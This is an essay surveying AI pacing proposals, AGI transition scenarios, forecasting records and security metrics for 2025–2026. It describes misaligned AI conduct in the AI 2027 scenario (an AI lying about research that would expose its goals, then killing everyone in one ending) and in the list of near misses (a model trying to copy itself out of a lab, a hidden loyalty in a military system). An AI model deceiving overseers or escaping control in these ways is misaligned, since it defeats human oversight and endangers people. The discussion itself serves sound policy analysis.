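The figures for superintelligence come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), and the others come from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). All the figures are uncertain because they depend on one model of a process that nobody has seen.

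Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is modest because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose each new model would make research 20% faster. In a 60-day wait, researchers with the old model do what would have taken 50 days with the new one, so they lose 10 days. A dozen such waits would delay research by 120 days.

Amodei had hoped to gain an extra year or two. Four months could still be valuable if AI has made safety research four times as fast, because researchers would complete 16 more months' worth of work. In the earlier example, this would raise the total from 32 to 48. If making AGI safe takes 40 months' worth of work, developers would succeed only with the extra four months. If it takes 120, they would need a delay of 22 months, far longer than the waiting period.

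Much of the dispute over pacing is about how much safety work remains. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international agreement. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares developers to people driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who should stop, not just slow down.

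Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, doesn't want to give up its benefits, and believes that developers can make it safe. His fear about authoritarian states is a much weaker objection if those states join the agreement and others can verify that they comply. His belief that a modest slowdown is enough is harder to defend, because it requires confidence about how difficult alignment is, and nobody has good evidence about that difficulty.

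### Limits on loss and on computing power

Pachocki proposes shared limits on how capable a model may become, based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. This ties the pace of capabilities to progress in safety, whereas a waiting period ends after a fixed time even if there has been no such progress.

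Companies would first need comparable measurements. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 91. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.57. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference.

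It is harder to prevent companies from improving their models in other ways. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the company's loss curve, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. As Lorica explains, a limit would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Developers could also spend the time finding better training methods.

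Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a company could cheat the limit. For example, a model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite loss on any text that contains one, but might otherwise be very capable. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones. Developers could also accumulate methods they don't use, so that capabilities jump when the limit ends or someone steals the methods. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because it gives safety researchers time and developers could lift the limit gradually.

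Lifland would prefer a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. In Cotra's simple model, the pace at which methods improve is proportional to the square root of the computing power available for experiments, so cutting that power by three quarters would halve the pace. Companies could give the spare chips to customers or safety researchers. But they could also return the chips to capabilities research within days, so a cap would need inspectors who could see how companies were using them.

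## Scenarios of the transition and the difficulty of forecasting it

A cap on computing power, or a wait before each new model, would lengthen the intermediate period. People would have more time to fix software and clean indoor air, but rival governments would also have more time to misjudge each other. Scenarios of the transition differ in how long this period lasts, whether AI improves attack or defence first, who has access to the strongest systems, and how well rivals can see each other's progress.

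### Five accounts of the years before AGI

*AI 2027* describes a race that produces superintelligence within about two years. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by the engineer Eric Drexler, describes a world of many specialised AI services. Aguirre wants people to stop deliberately before AGI, and *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his *Keep the Future Human*, explains what they could build instead. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world slowly, as electricity did. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held with the Canadian government in March 2025. One of the workshop's scenarios, "Precarious Precipice", is about powerful AI that falls just short of AGI.

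Not every author discusses all four variables, so some entries in the table are inferences from the rest of the account.

| Scenario | Length of the period | What AI improves first | Who has the strongest AI | What rivals can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race to superintelligence | About two years | Attack | One American company, with China months behind | A good deal, through spying |
| Many specialised services | Open-ended | Depends on what people build | Many companies and their customers | The products, but not every use |
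| Deliberate stop at tool AI | As long as people choose | Defence, through public investment | Most people have tools, with limits on dangerous models | A great deal, through inspections |
| Normal technology | Decades | Both at a similar pace | Almost everyone | Enough, because change is gradual |
| Precarious Precipice | Unknown, and may end suddenly | Possibly attack | Many companies and states, unevenly | Too little to tell whether AGI is near |

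In *AI 2027*, intermediate AI makes takeover more likely mainly by speeding up research. A fictional company, OpenBrain, automates programming in early 2027 and most AI research soon afterwards. China steals one of its models. OpenBrain's staff then discover that their AI has been lying about research that could expose its real goals, and they have to decide whether to continue.

In the ending that Buterin disputes, the people in charge keep racing and the AI kills everyone. In the other ending, as AI Futures Project summarises it, they go back to a weaker system that they can monitor and use it to build a superintelligence that obeys a committee of company leaders and officials. The committee happens to use its power well, but nobody could have stopped it from misusing that power. A small group therefore ends up in control even when the technical work succeeds. For events to go this way,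 automated research has to speed up progress enormously despite limited computing power, and the people in charge have to keep racing after a serious warning.

### Services, tools and ordinary technology

Drexler's systems do limited jobs with limited time and resources. A government planning a railway might ask several of them for rival plans, ask others to criticise the plans, and then choose one itself. Some systems would develop better ones, so technology could improve very quickly without any single machine improving itself or pursuing goals of its own. Intermediate AI would make takeover less likely, because people would have excellent tools for defence before anyone built a dangerous agent. Drexler argued that even a misaligned superintelligent agent need not threaten a world that had prepared in this way.

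General models have since overtaken most specialist systems, which makes Drexler's world of separate systems look dated. But a general model can still work as a set of services if each copy does one job and then stops. His scenario also requires customers to keep preferring such services to agents that work alone for days, which is a harder condition to meet. Even then, it offers little protection against people who use obedient services to plan a coup.

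Aguirre would prevent the dangerous agent by law. He worries about systems that combine autonomy, generality and great ability. A bidding program in an auction is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is extremely able, but none combines all three. "Tool AI" can be strong in one or two of these. If a tool acts by itself, he wants its makers to state the probability of a particular failure and justify the number, as engineers do for aircraft.

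As long as such a stop held, no AGI could attempt a takeover. People could still attempt one with tool AI, and Aguirre regards concentrated power as a real concern. His answer to whether society can manage tool AI is "a clear…maybe". He is hopeful about systems comparable to the best ones of early 2025, but those of December 2026 are much stronger and work alone for much longer. The stop requires every leading developer to take part and let others check its computers, because otherwise whoever ignored it would take the lead.

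Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a stop is necessary. They distinguish the invention of a technology from its spread, which takes much longer because organisations have to change how they work. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors, since owners had to redesign the buildings around them. In hospitals or power stations, regulation and the cost of mistakes slow adoption further. AI therefore gains power only as fast as people grant it, and people can limit its permissions, audit its work and keep ways to switch it off. On this view, intermediate AI raises the risk of takeover very little, and the best policy is to make society more resilient.

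Ordinary companies are slow to patch their software, which supports the view that new technology spreads slowly. But criminals don't need a regulator's approval to use a new model, so attack can spread faster than defence. An AI company can also use its own model for research on the day training finishes. Slow adoption by most users is therefore reassuring only if these fast users can't do decisive harm before the rest adapt.

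### Life on the precipice

The roughly 30 people at the CIGI workshop included security officials, AI researchers and people from industry. The organisers combined five rates of progress, two levels of control over AI and three possibilities for the number of leading developers, then chose five scenarios from the 30 resulting combinations. They left out a scenario in which progress stops at AGI, because they thought AGI would lead to superintelligence almost immediately.

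Precarious Precipice is set in 2030, when AI can finish jobs that take an expert several hours or days, but a few missing abilities hold back AGI. Nobody knows whether these obstacles will last another month or another decade. Participants described AGI as "always one innovation away". A country falls behind its rivals if it uses little AI, but if it uses a great deal, it may lose the ability to run its power grid without it. No country can easily choose a safe middle course alone, because its rivals face the same pressure.

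This world is vulnerable to takeover because many people have dangerous tools, a sudden advance could expose one country's nuclear weapons to another, and a society that has automated much of its work would be easier for a later AGI to control. Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider a plateau that governments impose less precarious than one that simply happens, because people would know it would last. The scenario requires strong AI to spread widely while those few obstacles remain.

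By December 2026, none of the five accounts fully matched events. AI research was speeding up, as in the race scenario, and AI could already finish many software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Strong models were spreading, as in the precipice scenario, while ordinary organisations were adapting as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. This combination is worrying because defence depends on those organisations.

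### Whether ambiguity or speed is the greater danger

In a collection on the AGI race written with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI. Governments can count a rival's missiles, but much of its progress in AI is hidden in private code, data and computers. A government that can't see what its rival has may assume the worst, which makes the security dilemma more dangerous. Kreps compares this period with 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and came into conflict over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

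She concludes that faster progress could be safer, as long as governments can keep up. AGI might then help prevent wars. For example, leaders could use it to simulate how the other side would react to a blockade before imposing one. Rivals could agree on common ways to test and report such simulations without having to share a system.

Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, argues in the same collection that speed is the problem because competitors cut corners. Companies sometimes used to hold back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers only days or weeks. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said that each might relax its safeguards if others did. One of Brundage's fears is a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other so quickly that people can't intervene. The superpowers had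 years to develop hotlines and other practices that made nuclear war less likely, whereas AI could change the military situation within weeks.

A simple calculation shows what each of them needs to be right about. If the chance of a disastrous crisis is *h* each year and the period lasts *L* years, then

P(crisis) = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*L*.

If the chance of a crisis is 2% a year, the total chance is 33% over a 20-year period and only 10% over a 5-year period. But if hurrying raises the yearly chance to 8%, the total over 5 years is 34%. Shortening the period to a quarter of its length therefore lowers the total risk only if the yearly risk rises less than about fourfold.

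The calculation also assumes that the danger ends when AGI arrives. Kreps's argument depends on a similar assumption, that AGI's arrival will clear up the ambiguity. This is doubtful, because in 2026 experts looking at the same published results couldn't agree on whether AGI was already here. Kreps also concedes that a government that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. A fast race makes it more tempting to hide progress.

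They disagree partly because they expect different timelines. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage expected that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Someone who expects decades of uncertainty has good reason to want it over sooner, but two years of frantic change would be a good reason to want more time.

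Kreps makes a good case about accidental wars, but Brundage's argument is stronger for takeover, because hardening and safety research take time and a quick arrival of AGI would cut them short. Both want governments to be able to track large concentrations of computing hardware, which would reduce ambiguity in a slow transition and recklessness in a fast one.

### Attacks meant to stop a rival's project

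Ambiguity is most dangerous when a government believes that a rival is about to win. It may then launch a preventive attack to weaken the rival before it can become more dangerous. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists possible targets, including data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the models and the researchers. The attacker could use missiles, hacking, assassination or sabotage so subtle that the victim might not recognise it.

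Suppose a government puts the chance that a rival's project will succeed at *b*, and the chance that an attack would stop it at *d*. If the rival's success would cost the government *v*, and the attack itself would cost *c*, including any retaliation, then attacking looks worthwhile when

*b* × *d* × *v* > *c*.

Let *v* be 100 and *d* be 30%. If an attack costs 5, the government will be tempted to attack once it thinks the rival has more than a 17% chance of success. For secret sabotage that costs only 0.5, the threshold is below 2%. If the attack would start a war that costs 40, it isn't worthwhile even if the rival is certain to succeed. Small, deniable attacks are therefore much harder to deter than large ones.

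Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack, and each changes a different part of this calculation. Protecting the project lowers *d*, but an attacker can look for whatever the defender left unprotected. Threatening retaliation raises *c*, but only if the victim could identify the attacker. Reassuring the rival, for example by sharing technology, lowers *v*, but governments are slow to trust an old enemy. He also advises whoever is ahead not to exaggerate how much AGI will increase its military power, since such claims raise both *b* and *v*, but companies looking for investors have a strong incentive to make them.

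A government might also decide that it doesn't need to attack. Mueller suggests that China could let American companies reach AGI first, steal or copy the results, and try to put them to better use. Sabotaging those companies would interfere with that plan.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other. Under the proposal, no state would try to dominate the world through AI because it would know that its rivals would disable the project. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that governments consider agreeing on "scaled and predictable" sabotage and retaliation, so that one incident doesn't grow into a war.

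An important weakness of the comparison with nuclear weapons is that everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, while a bid for dominance might look like an ordinary training run until it succeeded. Bombing a data centre might also achieve little if its owner had copied the model elsewhere. And the proposal works only if AI projects stay vulnerable, but Mueller's first approach is to protect them. He points out that American AI belongs to several companies with plenty of spare capacity, so even keeping it vulnerable on purpose would be difficult.

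If it worked, this kind of deterrence would make it harder for one government to take over the world. It would protect less against a misaligned AI, because rivals would sabotage a project only if they had noticed the danger. Fear of sabotage might also lead developers to work in secret, which would bring back the ambiguity that Kreps worries about.

### Why forecasts fail

All these arguments depend on expectations about what AI will be able to do and when, and experts disagree widely on both. Within a single collection published in September 2025, forecasts for the arrival of AGI range from the end of 2027 to about 2055.

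The transition is hard to forecast partly because AI abilities arrive unevenly, so a forecaster who is right about one field can easily be wrong about another. Brundage expected that by the end of 2025 AI would be superhuman in almost all of mathematics and coding and would make biological attacks dramatically easier. His forecast for mathematics was too early, but AI was proving famous conjectures within the following year. In biology, the trial with 153 beginners found no clear benefit from 2025's models.

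Steady progress can also have sudden effects. Suppose that a cyberattack has ten stages, each of which takes a person ten hours. When AI can do nine of them, the same person can carry out ten times as many attacks. Once AI can also do the tenth, people's time no longer limits the number of attacks. Extrapolating from the first nine stages would badly underestimate the effect of automating the tenth. Withers expects the greatest change in computer security to come from automating these last, hardest stages.

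Success in tests doesn't show how much an ability will matter in practice. Cyberattacks played only a modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, although many experts had expected them to be decisive because Russian hackers had cut off electricity to parts of the country in 2015 and 2016. Withers explains that a sophisticated attack can take months of preparation and thousands of hours of work, and that its target may no longer matter by the time the army needs the attack.

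Estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers also vary widely. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a randomised trial by METR found that experienced programmers took longer to complete tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. In a later survey, Anthropic's technical staff typically said that AI had doubled their coding speed. The tools, tasks and methods of measurement all differed, and a forecaster could have found support for expecting either a slowdown or a large speedup.

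The most informative evidence is often secret. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence about its research speed that METR found most informative, and outsiders usually can't tell how much computing power went into a new model. Secrecy also makes a lack of news hard to interpret. In its *AI 2027 Update* (April 2026), the forecasting company FutureSearch noted how little had emerged about China's AI plans and took this as a sign that China would matter less than *AI 2027* supposed. But if the public had a 70% chance of hearing little when China had a major secret project, and a 90% chance when it didn't, someone who began at 50% should lower the probability of such a project only to 44%.

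Finally, people react to forecasts, which can change the outcome. Suppose that hackers will break into 1,000 firms this year if nobody does anything, and that a forecast of *B* break-ins leads firms to prevent a share of 0.6 × *B*/1,000. If an agency predicts 1,000 break-ins, firms prevent 60% of them and 400 happen. If it predicts 400, firms prevent only 24% and 760 happen. The only forecast that comes true is 625. An agency that wants to protect people should still publish the higher figure of 1,000, even though it will look wrong afterwards.

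Attackers read forecasts as well. A report that hospitals will be slow to patch tells criminals where to look.

### What forecasters expected of 2026

*AI 2027* is easier to check than most scenarios because it gives dates and numbers. Its lead author, Kokotajlo, also had a good forecasting record. In 2021 he published an essay called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, that a reader who missed the date could have taken the essay for a somewhat garbled history of the following years. Alexander co-authored *AI 2027*, so his praise isn't independent.

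In the scenario, the leading company's revenue reaches a rate of $55 billion a year in 2026. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) that Anthropic's revenue for that quarter was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year. The scenario also includes a wide gap between the leader and everyone else. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, the leading companies are a year or two ahead of the best open models.

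| What the scenario expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| The leading company's revenue reaches $55 billion a year in 2026 | Anthropic passed this by the third quarter |
| AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 | METR's estimate for Anthropic's overall progress is similar, but very uncertain |
| The leader is 3–9 months ahead of its competitors | The lead was 0–2 months in early 2026 |
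| The best open models are a year or two behind | They were about half a year behind in cybersecurity |
| By late 2025, training in coding also makes a model a good hacker | Mythos Preview showed this clearly in April 2026 |
| In January 2027, the leader keeps a dangerous model to itself | Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview nine months earlier |

The scenario was accurate about what AI would be able to do and how much money it would earn, but less accurate about who would have it. Who has AI matters for takeover because several close competitors and strong open models give more people the means to do harm, but make it harder for any one of them to dominate the rest.

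Politics was harder to foresee, and nobody could have predicted the dispute between Anthropic and the US government from trends in computing power. The scenario has the Pentagon quietly hiring the leading company for work on hacking and data analysis. FutureSearch reports that Anthropic did sign a $200 million contract in July 2025. But in February 2026, after the company refused some of the government's demands, the Defense Secretary named it a "supply chain risk", a label normally reserved for firms connected to foreign adversaries. A federal judge blocked the designation.

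Overall scores are less informative than they look, because some of the successful predictions were easy and the most important ones, about automated research and misaligned goals, are for 2027. In early 2026 AI Futures Project judged that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that speed, a year of events in the scenario takes about 18 months. By mid-2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70–90%. A separate tally from April, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), counted 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and 4 as behind.

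A small correction to one measurement can move a forecast of AI progress by a year. During 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of programming moved later, to late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought it forward to mid-2028, partly because the length of the software tasks AI could complete seemed to be doubling every 4 months, not every 5.5. Going from tasks that take a day to tasks that take a working year requires about eight doublings, which is 44 months at the slower rate and 32 at the faster one.

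The September 2025 report by Withers is harder to score because it mostly describes possibilities without dates. Withers thought AI would probably help defenders slightly at first, but that this could change in the coming years. He thought AI would be especially dangerous if it learned to carry out whole attacks alone. Mythos Preview did this on a simulated network only seven months after the report. Even Anthropic, a leading developer, was too cautious when it told the American government in March 2025 to expect dramatic advances within two to four years.

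Withers most feared that automated attacks would become useful in war, for instance by shutting down a country's communications just as an invasion began. The AI-assisted attacks that became public in 2025 and 2026 mostly involved crime and spying. They relied heavily on known weaknesses, which fits his observation that unsophisticated methods were working well for attackers. He was therefore right about where AI's abilities were heading, but the effect on war remains unknown.

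### Disagreement at the end of 2026

More evidence hasn't brought informed people's forecasts much closer together. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, announced a shorter forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics.

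Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gave only about a 20% chance that an explosion in AI progress would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Patel and Erdil can draw different conclusions from the same theorems because proofs are unusually easy to check, so progress on them may not carry over to other work. Patel expects it to carry over to AI research. The later date is more plausible if other work depends more on slow experiments and on judgement that is hard to check.

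The difference matters for defence because a ten-year programme to clean the air in public buildings, starting in 2027, would finish before Erdil's median date but be less than half complete by Patel's. But even Erdil's figures give a 20% chance of such systems within about two years, which is far too high for a government to ignore.

AI may itself become useful for settling such questions. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before. In a separate comparison on questions from May to August, Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) found a statistical tie between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question.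 In spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events. A tie between AI and trained people doesn't refute this, but the gap closed so quickly that their prediction now looks much less likely to hold.

These contests reward forecasts that people can check within months, but forecasts of takeover can't be tested that quickly. Suppose one forecaster gives takeover a 1% chance each year and another gives it 0.1%. The first estimate implies about a 90% chance of ten years without a takeover, and the second about 99%, so a decade without one would barely show which estimate was better. AI forecasters also can't use evidence that companies keep secret. They could do more good by answering narrower questions, such as whether criminals will exploit a particular flaw within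 30 days.

### Measures that could track the balance

Questions of that kind need good data. For computer security, two of the most useful figures are the time from the disclosure of a flaw to its first use in an attack, *E*, and the time from disclosure until a given organisation installs the patch, *P*. The organisation is exposed to known attacks for

*W* = *P* − *E*

days, or not at all if it patches first. If attackers used the flaw before anyone disclosed it, *E* is negative and the exposure is longer.

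Suppose that attacks begin 10 days after a software flaw is disclosed, and a bank and a hospital both patch it after 30 days, so each is exposed for 20 days. AI then cuts the attackers' time to 2 days and the bank's to 15, while the hospital still takes 30. The bank's exposure falls to 13 days and the hospital's rises to 28. Their average exposure barely changes, from 20 days to 20.5, so governments should publish separate figures for hospitals, power companies and their own networks.

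Other measures could cover biology and the danger of a coup:

| Measure | Change that favours defence | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from disclosure to exploitation | Longer | Nobody may have noticed the first attack |
| Time to patch in essential services | Shorter | A patch may leave other weaknesses open |
| Cost for AI to break into a standard test network | Higher | The network may be unlike real ones |
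| Lag between the best closed and open models | Longer | Defenders may not have the closed models |
| Share of DNA suppliers that refuse a dangerous test order | Higher | An attacker needs only one that accepts |
| Time from an outbreak's start to its detection | Shorter | An engineered disease may spread differently |
| Share of a country's armed force that works without soldiers | Lower | Governments may keep it secret |

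The tests have to stay the same long enough to show a trend, like the fixed basket of goods in Lynn-Jones's comparison with inflation. This is difficult with AI, because a network that no model can break into one year may be easy for all of them the next. Testers could run the old and new tests side by side for a year before retiring the old ones.

Counts of attacks need particular care because they depend on how many victims report them. If 100 attacks happen every month and the share reported rises from 20% to 60%, the official figure triples without any increase in danger. Participants in the CIGI workshop wanted a reporting system like the one in aviation, where airlines and pilots report near misses as well as accidents. Near misses are especially valuable for understanding takeover, because there may be no chance to learn from a successful one. They should include a model's failed attempt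 to copy itself out of a laboratory and a secret loyalty that auditors find in a military system.

Organisations may also try to improve a security metric without improving their security. A software company could shorten its reported patching time by delaying disclosure of a flaw until the patch was ready, so inspectors would need to know when the company first learned of the flaw.

The workshop's participants also wanted governments to decide in advance what they would do when a measure reached a certain level. For example, a health ministry could promise to send engineers to any hospital whose exposure stayed above 14 days for three months. Such commitments wouldn't require anyone to agree on when AGI will arrive.
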